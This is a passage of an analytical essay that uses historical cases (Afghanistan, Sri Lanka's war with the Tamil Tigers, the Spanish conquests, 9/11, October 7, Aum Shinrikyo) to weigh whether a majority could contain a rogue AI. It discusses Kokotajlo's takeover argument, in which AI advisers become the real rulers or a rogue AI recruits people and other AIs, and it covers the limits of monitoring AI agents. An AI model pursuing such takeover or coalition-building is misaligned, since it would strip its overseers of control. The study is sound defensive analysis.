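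A majority's resources are an advantage only while it controls them. After their victory, the Taliban inherited much of what the other side had paid for, including American-funded weapons, equipment and buildings that became the core of their security forces, according to Fox News' *Analyst highlights warning signs, threat posed from Afghanistan evacuation*.

The Taliban defeated both the United States and the Afghan government, but for different reasons. The Taliban's army never endangered the United States, which left because three successive presidents judged that winning was not worth what it would take. That is close to Mack's account. The Afghan government had everything at stake, so by Mack's argument it should have fought hardest, but it fell because its members lost confidence in one another. This second defeat is more worrying for the view that a majority can contain a rogue minority,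 because the same loss of confidence could affect a majority that cares a great deal about surviving.

### The defeat of the Tamil Tigers

In Sri Lanka, by contrast, the government defeated the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate state for the island's Tamil minority. The war began in 1983, and for most of its 26 years the government seemed unable to win. Arreguín-Toft's appendix lists a "Tamil Rebellion" from 1983 to 1990 as a war that the strong side did not win.

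The Tigers were unusually capable. At their height they governed much of the north and east, with their own courts and police, and had a fleet of attack boats and a few light aircraft. Their suicide bombers killed Rajiv Gandhi, a former Indian prime minister, in 1991 and Sri Lanka's president in 1993. In 2001 they raided the country's main airport and destroyed or damaged about half of the national airline's fleet. They did great damage and survived for a long time, but they could not take over even the region they claimed.

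The Tigers lost several advantages before the final campaign. India had trained Tamil militants in the early 1980s, but it outlawed the Tigers after Gandhi's murder, leaving them without a friendly neighbor. In 2004 their eastern commander, known as Colonel Karuna, broke away with several thousand fighters and later helped the government, giving the army the kind of information it had lacked. Dozens of countries banned the Tigers, which made it harder for them to raise money among Tamils abroad.

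The government, meanwhile, became better organized. Mahinda Rajapaksa won the presidency in 2005, and his brother Gotabaya ran the defense ministry. They gave the generals a single aim and a great deal of money, and the army grew from roughly 120,000 soldiers to about 200,000. The navy hunted down the ships the Tigers used as floating warehouses and sank several of them more than a thousand miles from Sri Lanka. The Tigers may have had 10,000 to 20,000 fighters, and they could not replace their losses or their heavy weapons.

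The Tigers also chose to fight for territory. A group that runs a state has towns, roads and a front line to defend, and its soldiers are much easier to find than guerrillas in a crowd. Both sides now used what Arreguín-Toft calls a direct approach, and the Tigers had moved most of the way back to the open battle Lanchester described, in which an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers. The Sri Lankan army took their capital, Kilinochchi, in January 2009 and killed their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, in May.

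In the last months of the war, the Tigers forced hundreds of thousands of civilians to retreat with them into a shrinking strip of coast and shot some who tried to escape. The army shelled the strip, including areas it had told civilians were safe. A United Nations panel found in 2011 that as many as 40,000 civilians might have died, a figure the government rejected. Kress concludes from his models that a state cannot wipe out an insurgency unless it ignores civilian casualties, and Sri Lanka came close to ignoring them. Civilian deaths usually bring insurgents new recruits, but Sri Lanka had enclosed the people whom these deaths might have driven to join the Tigers, so they had little time to do so.

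One war is not enough evidence to tell which of these causes mattered most, because nearly everything changed in the government's favor within about five years. Some officers credit the unity of command and others the naval campaign, while critics point to the disregard for civilians. Comparing the war with Afghanistan doesn't settle the question, because several things differed there at once. Unlike the Tigers, the Taliban had a refuge and a divided opponent that could leave. The Tigers faced a government that was fighting for its own country.

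The two wars show that which side appears to have won can depend heavily on when one judges. The stronger side seemed to have won in Afghanistan in 2002 and to have failed in the Tamil war in 1990. Sri Lanka's government had time to reverse that failure because nothing the Tigers did, including killing a president, could destroy the state in one blow, so it could lose battles for twenty years, change its leaders and strategy, and try again.

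## The Spanish seizure of the Aztec and Inca empires

In the sixteenth century, two Spanish expeditions of a few hundred men ended up in charge of empires with millions of subjects, one in Mexico and the other in Peru. These conquests are among the clearest cases of takeover by a tiny force, which is much rarer than the usual insurgent victory of outlasting an opponent that goes home. Both expeditions captured the emperor before fighting a major battle against his army.

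### Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519 with about 500 men, a little over a dozen horses and a few cannons. He had no authority to conquer, and the governor of Cuba wanted him arrested. He destroyed his ships so that his men could not go home, then marched toward the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people.

On the way to Tenochtitlan, Cortés fought several battles against Tlaxcala (David Carballo, *Native conquistadors*, Oxford University Press, 2021), a state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. Tlaxcala's leaders then joined the Spaniards and supplied food, a refuge, knowledge of how the Aztecs fought, and eventually tens of thousands of warriors.

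The emperor, Moctezuma, received Cortés in the capital in November. Within about a week Cortés had taken him hostage, and for several months Cortés gave orders through him. Much of the evidence for this comes from Cortés himself, who needed to justify an illegal expedition, and some historians doubt that he controlled much outside the palace. Still, no Aztec army attacked him that winter, although he was on an island and the Aztecs could cut its causeways.

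In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés with a force about twice the size of Cortés's. Cortés left a garrison with the emperor Moctezuma. He then surprised Narváez at night and absorbed most of the defeated men into his army. While he was away, the garrison massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rebelled. Cortés marched back through nearly empty streets and rejoined the garrison in the palace without a fight, but the Aztecs soon besieged him there. Moctezuma could no longer calm the Aztecs, because they had turned to his brother Cuitláhuac. Moctezuma soon died, killed by stones his own people threw according to Spanish accounts, or by the Spaniards according to native ones.

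On the night of June 30 the Spaniards tried to slip out along a causeway, but the Aztecs caught them. Cortés had between 1,000 and 2,000 Spaniards with him, and estimates of how many were killed or captured range from 800 to 1,200. About 4,000 Tlaxcalans were also killed or captured. The Spaniards had the same steel and horses as before, and far more men than they had landed with, but they had lost surprise and a useful hostage. A week later, at Otumba, a much larger Aztec army intercepted the survivors. Cortés escaped by again targeting the leadership. A few of his horsemen killed the Aztec commander, and the army broke up.

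Tlaxcala could have destroyed the surviving Spaniards but sheltered them instead. Smallpox, which had probably arrived with Narváez's men, reached the capital that autumn and killed Cuitláhuac. In May 1521 Cortés returned with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 small warships built for the lake, and between 50,000 and 200,000 native allies. The defenders held out for eleven weeks, until the besiegers captured Cuauhtémoc, the last Aztec emperor.

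### Pizarro in Peru, 1532–1533

Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca empire in September 1532 with 168 soldiers, 62 of them on horseback. An epidemic had killed the previous emperor and his heir a few years earlier. Two of the emperor's other sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, had then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had just won. He was resting near the town of Cajamarca with an army of 30,000 to 80,000.

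Atahualpa knew the Spaniards were coming. His envoys had visited them, and he let them climb through a mountain pass so steep that a handful of defenders could have stopped an army there. According to the chronicles, he meant to capture them, keep a weaponsmith, a horseman and a barber, and kill the rest. His scouts could count Pizarro's men, but there was still a detection lag because he did not imagine that so few would attack him.

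On November 16 Atahualpa accepted an invitation to the town square. He left his warriors outside and brought several thousand attendants, nearly all unarmed. A friar handed him a religious book, Atahualpa threw it down, and Pizarro signaled to the soldiers he had hidden around the square. In about half an hour they killed some 2,000 people and captured the emperor alive, without losing a soldier. The army outside, which outnumbered the Spaniards by at least 170 to 1, scattered without fighting. Pizarro's secretary, Francisco Xérez, was there and wrote the most influential early account, according to Brown University's *Verdadera relación de la conquista del Perú*.

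Atahualpa spent the next eight months as a prisoner. He offered to fill a room about 22 feet by 17 with gold, to well above a man's height, and his generals sent treasure instead of trying to rescue him. He told Pizarro that nobody in the land would move without his permission. Huáscar, whom Atahualpa's generals had captured, was killed on the road, probably on Atahualpa's orders, so the empire lost the one other man it might have united around. Spanish reinforcements arrived in the spring. Pizarro had Atahualpa executed in July 1533 and entered Cuzco, the capital, that November, with help from peoples who had suffered under Atahualpa.

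A captive ruler does more harm to a chain of command than a dead one. A dead ruler is replaced by someone who can fight, but a captive still holds the office, so each general must either obey orders he suspects the enemy dictated or disobey a living sovereign and perhaps get him killed. The Aztecs took about seven months to replace Moctezuma, and once they had a free leader, they nearly destroyed Cortés within days. In Peru, Pizarro's capture of the emperor kept the largest army on the continent almost inactive for eight months, and Pizarro used that time to find allies.

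By 1536 the Inca had learned a great deal about fighting the Spaniards. Manco, whom Pizarro had installed as a puppet emperor, escaped, besieged Cuzco for ten months and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But by then thousands of Andeans, including some of Manco's brothers, were fighting for the Spaniards, and he could not retake the city.

### Kokotajlo's argument about AI

The best-known attempt to draw a lesson about AI from these events is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), by Daniel Kokotajlo, then writing for the research group AI Impacts. He wrote it to rebut the idea that an AI could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined, and later named Christiano as one of the people he had in mind.

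His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized ports around the Indian Ocean in the years up to 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannons. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even with a tiny share of the resources, only a modest lead in technology and cunning, little knowledge of the place, and bitter internal quarrels. He therefore thought a takeover by a small AI less implausible than people often assume. Such a takeover might look like a conflict between humans, in which one faction with AI advisers defeats another and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

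Kokotajlo asked what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubted they would have conquered Mexico, so he thought equipment could not be the whole explanation. He guessed that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spaniards had gained from earlier conquests in the Caribbean and elsewhere. He wrote down predictions before reading a long nineteenth-century history, then graded them in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. The predictions about experience did well. For example, Pizarro had talked to Cortés before setting out, while the Inca had never heard of the Aztecs' fate.

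Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that epidemics explain these conquests better than skill does. Kokotajlo answered that even if disease destroyed 90 percent of an empire's strength, a force that beat an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. This assumes that an empire's strength falls in proportion to its population. But a state that loses its ruler, his heir and many of its officials may be unable to act at all, in which case its strength has fallen by much more than its population.

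The timing of the epidemics supports Kokotajlo's argument better in Mexico than in Peru. Cortés held Moctezuma for months before smallpox reached Mexico, and the disease later killed his allies as well as his enemies. In Peru, the epidemic came before the Spanish conquest and set off the civil war. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three history books. The caveat seems right for Peru, though it may not limit his conclusion much, since civil wars are common and the arrival of very powerful AI could itself be disruptive.

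Critics also dispute how large the military gap was. If it was enormous, these cases are weak evidence about an AI with a modest lead. At Kokotajlo's June 2020 talk, published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Filan asked whether armor that Aztec weapons could not pierce amounted to a godlike power. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards had swapped their steel for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He ranked horses as the most important technology, followed by steel armor, steel weapons and guns, with the lake warships perhaps essential in Mexico. The slaughter on the causeway supports him, because an overwhelming advantage would not have disappeared when the Aztecs chose a new leader.

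### Whether the majority was ever one side

Historians have a more basic objection to the story of a few hundred men defeating millions. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall denies that small, vastly outnumbered bands of Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of the book, he argues that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

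The numbers at Tenochtitlan support his claim. Spaniards made up at most 2 percent of the besieging army, which may well have been as large as the force defending the city. In terms of Christiano's thought experiment, the 1 percent had already recruited a large part of the 99 before the decisive battle. The conquerors obscured this in their own reports. Pedro de Alvarado, who commanded the garrison during the festival massacre, invaded Guatemala in 1524 with thousands of warriors from central Mexico. Ovando, in *From the Valleys to the Highlands, Nahua Conquistadors in Sixteenth Century Guatemala*, notes that Alvarado left these warriors out of his letters to Cortés until he inadvertently revealed their numbers in the second.

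These allies had good reasons to join. The people of Quauhquechollan, a subject town, asked the Spaniards for help because Aztec warriors had attacked them and destroyed their harvests. The Aztecs taxed other city-states but mostly let them run their own affairs, so there was no Mexican nation to betray. Carballo therefore rejects the old charge that such allies were traitors.

It is harder to explain how 2 percent of the winning side came to rule the other 98. Kokotajlo asked a version of this question himself, wondering why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' feuds and ended up in control. According to Oxford University Press, part of the answer is that the allies expected the new power to collect tribute and otherwise leave them alone, as the old one had, whereas Spain was beginning to build an empire of direct control. Tlaxcala did receive exemptions from tribute, somewhat better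 jobs and the right to bear arms in return for its help, according to *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*. Each group could gain by joining the Spaniards against a neighbor, even though all of them together would have done better to expel the Spaniards while they still could.

In his talk, Kokotajlo described conquest as mainly a matter of persuading people to obey. People tend to side with the claimant they expect others to side with, and each victory brings allies for the next fight. This resembles the chain of surrenders in Afghanistan, except that in the Spanish conquests the people who switched sides also did the fighting. Defeats could also drive allies away. When the Aztecs routed an assault in June 1521 and sacrificed dozens of captured Spaniards, most of the Spaniards' allies went home. They returned after a prophecy that the Spaniards would be dead within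 days proved false. So when a majority faces a rogue AI, the resources the majority starts with matter less than how many of those who control them the rogue could win over. These could be people or, as some experiments with misbehaving agents suggest, other AIs.

One reader of Kokotajlo's predictions doubted that "conquest" was the right word, since most people in the region did not come under close Spanish control until much later. Kokotajlo replied that what matters is when the last realistic chance to expel the invaders passes, even if the consequences take much longer to arrive. This is also a sensible test for an AI takeover, though people may not notice when their last chance to prevent one has passed.

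### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denied that he had cherry-picked his examples. He wrote that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and that the conquistadors had few failures. When an audience member asked about failures, he recalled perhaps a dozen parties that wandered, found little and starved. He had also found the example of Albuquerque by looking for another conqueror, a search that was unlikely to turn up failures. Even Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513.

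Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten, tried to conquer Florida in 1528. He marched inland with about 300 men and 40 horses, a force larger than Pizarro's. At Apalachee, in the north, he took a chief hostage, and the chief's people attacked him the next day. Their arrows went through Spanish armor. His men retreated to the coast, ate their horses, melted down their stirrups to make nails and put to sea in homemade boats. Only four members of the inland party reached Mexico City, eight years later.

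Hernando de Soto's expedition is an even better test, because he had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. He landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and more than 200 horses, and seized one chief after another to get food and porters. In 1540 one of these hostages, Tascalusa, led him to a fortified town called Mabila, where warriors were hiding in the houses, as the Spaniards had done at Cajamarca. The Spaniards burned the town and killed a great many people, but most of Soto's men were wounded and they lost much of their equipment. Soto died by the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men survived the expedition.

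The Narváez and Soto expeditions had steel, horses and experienced leaders but still failed, so those advantages were not enough for conquest. Hunger and the lack of gold weaken the comparison with the Aztec and Inca conquests, because they gave Narváez and Soto less reason to stay. But the Maya of Yucatán, who had no single ruler either, held off the Spaniards far longer than the Aztecs did, and their last independent kingdom fell only in 1697.

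Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince*, printed in 1532, helps explain the pattern. Machiavelli thought that a state with one master and obedient servants, like Ottoman Turkey, was hard to invade because nobody inside would help, but easy to hold once the ruler was gone. A kingdom of restless barons, like France, was easy to invade but hard to hold. The Aztec and Inca empires had the weaknesses of both, with subjects eager to let an invader in and a single ruler whose capture paralyzed everyone else. Striking first was decisive there. In Florida, it gained the Spaniards only one chief at a time, because each town had its own chief and had usually heard what happened to the last one.

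## Surprise attacks on 11 September 2001 and 7 October 2023

The conquistadors used surprise to capture a ruler and then his empire. Al-Qaeda's attack on the United States on September 11, 2001, and Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, also caught much stronger opponents off guard, but neither group could use that surprise to gain power. Both defenders had received good warnings.

### What American agencies knew before September 11

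Al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist network, sent 19 men to hijack four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field. Nearly 3,000 people died. The 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks, estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000 and that al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year. The United States spent about $300 billion on defense in 2001, roughly 10,000 times al-Qaeda's annual spending.

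Between January 20 and September 10, 2001, the president's daily intelligence briefings included more than 40 articles about bin Laden. Most of the threats seemed to concern targets overseas, where the government reacted strongly, moving the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain and closing the embassy in Yemen. It did little at home. According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, "No one was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets." The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was watching for threats abroad, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was waiting for evidence of terrorist cells already inside the country.

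The best chance to find the plot involved two future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. The CIA tracked Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000 and knew he had an American visa, but it did not put him on a watchlist or tell the FBI. In March, when the two men were living in San Diego under their own names, a cable reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people opened it, but none acted. CIA desk officers covered places rather than individual suspects, and the officer who had handled the Kuala Lumpur meeting had moved on to other work.

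On June 11, 2001, an FBI analyst showed photographs from Kuala Lumpur to agents in New York investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the USS Cole, an American destroyer. The agents asked why anyone had followed the men in the photographs. The analyst had reports that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but their markings barred her from sharing them with criminal investigators without permission. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's U.S. visa. He believed he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information, so he volunteered nothing. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

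In August the FBI realized that Mihdhar was probably in the country. An analyst marked her request for a search "Routine", which gave the New York office 30 days to respond. The office assigned it to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. An experienced agent from the Cole investigation wanted to help, but the analyst told him he couldn't because of "the wall", the rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases. The Commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules and that he could have started looking at once.

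A different rule kept FBI agents in Minneapolis from searching the laptop of Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion by trying to learn to fly a Boeing 747 with almost no experience. The agents had him arrested for overstaying his visa. The warrant they sought required evidence that he was working for a foreign power, and lawyers at FBI headquarters did not think his link to a Chechen rebel leader was enough. A Minneapolis supervisor told headquarters he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center. Two days after the attacks, British intelligence learned that Moussaoui had trained in an al-Qaeda camp.

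Most of these rules had sensible purposes, such as protecting secret sources and keeping prosecutors from using intelligence powers to avoid the limits on criminal searches. Together they greatly slowed coordination within the government, but it is unclear whether removing any one of them would have prevented the attack. In *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), another chapter of its report, the 9/11 Commission doubted that watchlisting Mihdhar and Hazmi would have been enough, because neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda had replaced other men who could not enter the country. The commission thought that arresting the pair, or publicizing Moussaoui's arrest, might have derailed the plot.

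### How surprise expired in about an hour

The September 11 attackers relied on a widespread belief that hijackers want to negotiate. Airlines trained crews not to confront hijackers. In 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judged a suicide hijacking unlikely because it would give the hijackers no opportunity to bargain for the release of prisoners. The belief that hijackers want to negotiate was reasonable until the first plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. on September 11.

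United 93, the fourth plane, took off at 8:42, more than 25 minutes behind schedule and four minutes before the first plane hit the World Trade Center. At 9:19 Ed Ballinger, a United dispatcher, began warning his flights on his own initiative. His message reached the cockpit of United 93 at 9:24. The puzzled pilot asked him to confirm it at 9:26, and the hijackers attacked at 9:28.

At least ten passengers and two crew members then reached people on the ground by phone. They discussed the attacks on the World Trade Center in at least five of the calls. According to one caller, they voted on whether to rush the hijackers. The passengers attacked at 9:57, and within six minutes the hijackers crashed the plane to avoid losing control of it. It was about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington, where the hijackers had meant to hit the Capitol or the White House.

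The surprise lasted 71 minutes, from the first crash to the passengers' revolt on United 93. The government adapted more slowly. At 9:07 air traffic controllers in Boston asked the FAA's national command center to tell pilots to secure their cockpits, but the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the command center did so. The order allowing fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners reached the regional air defense headquarters 28 minutes after United 93 crashed, and the headquarters never passed it on to the fighter pilots.

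Unlike the government, the passengers knew which plane was in danger and needed nobody's permission to act. They were also lucky that their plane took off late, so both World Trade Center crashes had happened before the hijacking began. At least one passenger on the plane that hit the Pentagon also learned of those crashes by phone, but no more than about 20 minutes before her own plane crashed. An immigration inspector in Orlando had also helped the United 93 passengers in August by refusing entry to the man who was probably meant to be their flight's fifth hijacker.

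The method was much less likely to work afterward. In December 2001 passengers and crew on another flight overpowered Richard Reid as he tried to light a bomb in his shoe, and airlines soon installed stronger cockpit doors. An attack that exploits a false belief usually works only until the victims learn that the belief is false, which gives the attacker a reason to strike many targets at once. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who proposed the September 11 plot, claimed that his first version involved ten planes.

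### The plan Israel had and did not believe

Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel early on October 7, 2023. The Israeli army later counted about 5,500 attackers, according to JNS. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had about 170,000 soldiers on active duty and several hundred thousand reservists, but All Israel News reports that fewer than 700 were on the border. Like the rogue that attacks one of 100 evenly guarded sites, Hamas outnumbered the defenders where it attacked, by about eight to one.

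Hamas had begun discussing a large attack after its 2014 war with Israel, according to DW. Israel's domestic security agency, Shin Bet, first learned of a plan in 2018, as Michigan Public (2025) reports, and military intelligence obtained a detailed version in 2022. This version, which Israeli officers called "Jericho Wall", described a surprise assault on the Gaza Division, the army unit that guarded the border.

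Israeli military intelligence judged the plan unrealistic. Its officers believed that an 11-day war in May 2021 had deterred Hamas and that Yahya Sinwar, the group's leader in Gaza, was a pragmatist who did not want a major conflict, according to FDD (2025). Hamas encouraged this belief by staying out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group, in 2022 and 2023. Analysts could reasonably have taken this restraint as evidence of deterrence, but a group saving its strength for a larger attack would also have held back.

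Some junior soldiers did not accept the official view. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, describe a military intelligence sergeant they call "V", who noticed that Hamas was training for the operations in Jericho Wall. Shortly before the attack, V wrote to senior officers that the plan no longer existed only on paper. A lieutenant colonel had answered V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." The sentries who watched the border cameras, most of them young women, also reported preparations. Hanauer and Connell conclude that a rigid hierarchy stifled dissent, especially from women, and that leaders had moved intelligence resources from Gaza to threats they considered more serious, such as Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah.

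The plan also failed to reach people who might have acted on it. The army's chief of staff knew nothing about it, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Roni Numa, a retired general who led a later investigation into the army's handling of Jericho Wall, was shocked to learn that some officers had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. The night before the attack, officers noticed unusual signs in Gaza and informed the offices of the prime minister and the defense minister, but the ministers' military secretaries did not wake them.

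### How the border defenses failed together

In 2021 Israel finished a new barrier around Gaza at a cost of more than $1 billion. It combined a fence and an underground wall with cameras, radar and remote-controlled machine guns, so a few soldiers could guard a long border if the equipment warned them in time.

The attack began at 6:29 a.m. Hamas fired thousands of rockets, which sent soldiers into shelters, and used drones to drop explosives on cameras, gun towers and communications masts. Its fighters then broke through the fence in 114 places and stormed the Gaza Division's headquarters and the nearby base at Nahal Oz. The attack thus disabled the sensors, the sentries at Nahal Oz who were watching the camera feeds, and the commanders who would have sent help.

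If ten layers of defense each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion attempts. But if all ten depend on one control room that fails one time in ten, they will all fail together at least one time in ten. Israel's border defenses were much closer to the second case than their planners seem to have realized.

The army admitted that the Gaza Division "was effectively defeated for several hours", according to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*. Some commanders resorted to Google Maps and civilian phones, The Jewish Chronicle reports. Aircraft arrived quickly, but their crews had trouble telling attackers from soldiers and civilians. The army needed hours to regain control of the border area and days to clear it of attackers. Israel knew almost at once that it was under attack, but took much longer to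 work out how large the attack was and where to send its troops.

Residents often had to defend themselves. Village security squads saved lives in several communities, according to i24NEWS. Like the passengers of United 93, they acted before their government could. But the surprise lasted longer in Israel, because Hamas had damaged the system that Israel's commanders would have used to see what was happening, while the people on United 93 could phone someone who was watching television.

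Most of this evidence comes from the army's investigations of itself. A panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed 25 of them in 2025, and the army ordered Numa's investigation because nobody had properly examined the handling of Jericho Wall. *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) reports that Israel had not set up an independent state commission by October 2026, three years after the attack. The inquiries so far have therefore examined the army much more thoroughly than the politicians who set its priorities.

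### Why warnings fail

The classic account of such failures is Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book about Pearl Harbor. She distinguished signals, the clues to a coming attack, from noise, the much larger mass of clues that point elsewhere or mean nothing. American officials had many signals of Japan's plans in 1941 but could not pick them out from the noise. The Commission quotes her observation that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant signals".

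The warnings in 2001 contained a great deal of noise. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, told the 9/11 Commission that warnings about terrorism numbered in the tens of thousands and probably the hundreds of thousands. Many officials expected an attack around July 4, but none came. The deputy defense secretary wondered whether bin Laden was making threats to study how America reacted.

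Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in the 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision* that intelligence failures are inevitable. Reforms can make them rarer, but each has drawbacks. An agency that lowers its threshold for sounding the alarm will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, which are expensive and make people more likely to ignore the next warning. In the spring of 1973, for example, Israel prepared for an Egyptian attack that did not come. That October it dismissed similar signs, and Egypt and Syria attacked.

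The problem is especially bad for rare events. Suppose an enemy attacks on one day in 1,000, and a warning system sounds the alarm on 90 percent of those days but also on 5 percent of quiet days. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018.

Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, there would be 10 attacks and 9,990 quiet days. The system would catch nine of the attacks and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

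A more sensitive system might catch 99 percent of attacks but sound the alarm on 20 percent of quiet days. Over those 27 years, it would catch about one more attack but raise about 1,500 more false alarms. If officials tired of these and ignored half of all alarms, they would respond to only five attacks, compared with nine under the less sensitive system. People who monitor AI agents for rare misbehavior face the same tradeoff, and they too have missed alerts.

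Sharing information can greatly reduce false alarms. If a second system is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, both would sound false alarms on only about 25 of the 9,990 quiet days. Both would detect about eight of the ten attacks, so roughly one joint alarm in four would be real. However, acting only on joint alarms would mean missing about two attacks instead of one. The CIA and FBI could have gained a similar benefit by comparing what they knew about Mihdhar. Sharing information might have helped less in Israel, because many senior officers held the same assumption about Hamas and would have made the same mistake.

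Wohlstetter's theory fits the evidence from October 7 less well than that from September 11. Israel had Hamas's plan, and a sergeant had matched it to Hamas's training. According to JNS, Turgeman's panel concluded that the surprise "did not emerge from a vacuum or a lack of information". Noise may explain why nobody knew the date, but not why the army treated the whole plan as fantasy.

Betts's pessimism is compatible with the view that the failures of 2001 and 2023 were avoidable, since a country may be able to avoid any one failure but cannot avoid all of them. The Commission pointed out that American agencies had spent decades developing methods for anticipating surprise attacks but had not applied them to al-Qaeda's possible use of aircraft, and concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried." Hanauer and Connell think Israel could probably have prevented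 or greatly limited the October 7 attack by acting on the information it already had.

Israel's history supports Betts's warning that an official devil's advocate can turn into a ritual that people learn to ignore. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up an office whose job was to argue against the prevailing view. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) argues that groupthink, contempt for the enemy and faith in technology still returned before October 7, even though Israelis had studied the 1973 failure for decades.

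If some warnings will always fail, defenders need measures that don't depend on them. Strong cockpit doors would have helped on September 11 even if nobody had known the hijackers' names. A few thousand more soldiers near Gaza would have made the October 7 attack much harder, whatever their commanders believed about Sinwar's intentions. No country can afford such measures everywhere, but an enemy's detailed plan is good evidence about where to put them.

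### What the attackers gained

Both attackers did enormous damage but lost heavily, and neither came close to taking over. By 2004 the United States and its allies had killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders and driven the Taliban from power. Bin Laden had gone ahead with the attack over the objections of the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, and many of his own senior lieutenants. American forces killed bin Laden in 2011. Al-Qaeda survived as a loose set of regional branches, but it never carried out another attack in the United States on the scale of 11 September.

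Israel killed Sinwar in 2024, along with most of Hamas's other senior commanders in Gaza. Hamas survived, though much weaker, and still had fighters and controlled part of Gaza when a ceasefire began in October 2025. It also won the release of thousands of Palestinian prisoners in exchange for hostages. The people of Gaza suffered most from the war, which killed tens of thousands of them and destroyed most of their homes.

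The defenders' own reactions added to the harm that the attacks did directly. Military operations and reconstruction in Afghanistan cost the United States nearly $2 million for every dollar that al-Qaeda spent on the plot. In 2004 bin Laden boasted of a ratio of a million to one. The United States also invaded Iraq in 2003, partly out of fear of terrorism, although Iraq had played no part in the attacks. About 4,500 American service members and hundreds of thousands of Iraqis died in the war and the violence that followed. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the 11 September attacks because people avoided flying and drove instead.

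Israel's reaction is harder to judge, partly because it was fighting an enemy on its border that had just killed about 1,200 people. Israel also badly weakened Hezbollah, which had begun firing at it the day after the Hamas attack. But *Eyal Zamir after 18 months* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) described an army fighting on six fronts with too few troops and facing disputes over its budget. The war left Israel more isolated, and the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for its prime minister.

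Not all of these costs were achievements of the attackers. Leaders chose how to respond, and some of their choices made later attacks harder. America's wasted spending did not give al-Qaeda the Middle East it wanted, and most terrorist groups never achieve their political aims. Still, a small group that cannot overpower a majority may be able to provoke it into harming itself and others. A larger share of resources offers little protection against this, because a richer majority can also spend more on a mistaken response.

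## Aum Shinrikyo and why most terrorist groups fail

A few years before the September 11 attacks, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo set out to kill far more people than those attacks did. It was probably richer than al-Qaeda, and it had scientists, its own laboratories and several years in which the police mostly left it alone. Its two large attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed 22 people, including some who died of their injuries many years later.

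### A rich cult with its own laboratories

Shoko Asahara started Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He first taught that his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse, later that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts the cult's membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) puts its worldwide membership at 20,000 to 40,000 and reports one leader's estimate that it was worth about $1.5 billion. That leader may well have exaggerated, but Aum could spend millions of dollars on weapons.

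Only about a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle personally carried out the murders and attacks, in a country with more than 200,000 police officers. Ordinary followers helped staff the weapons facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for. Each crime made it harder for members of the inner circle to leave, because they could now go to prison for it.

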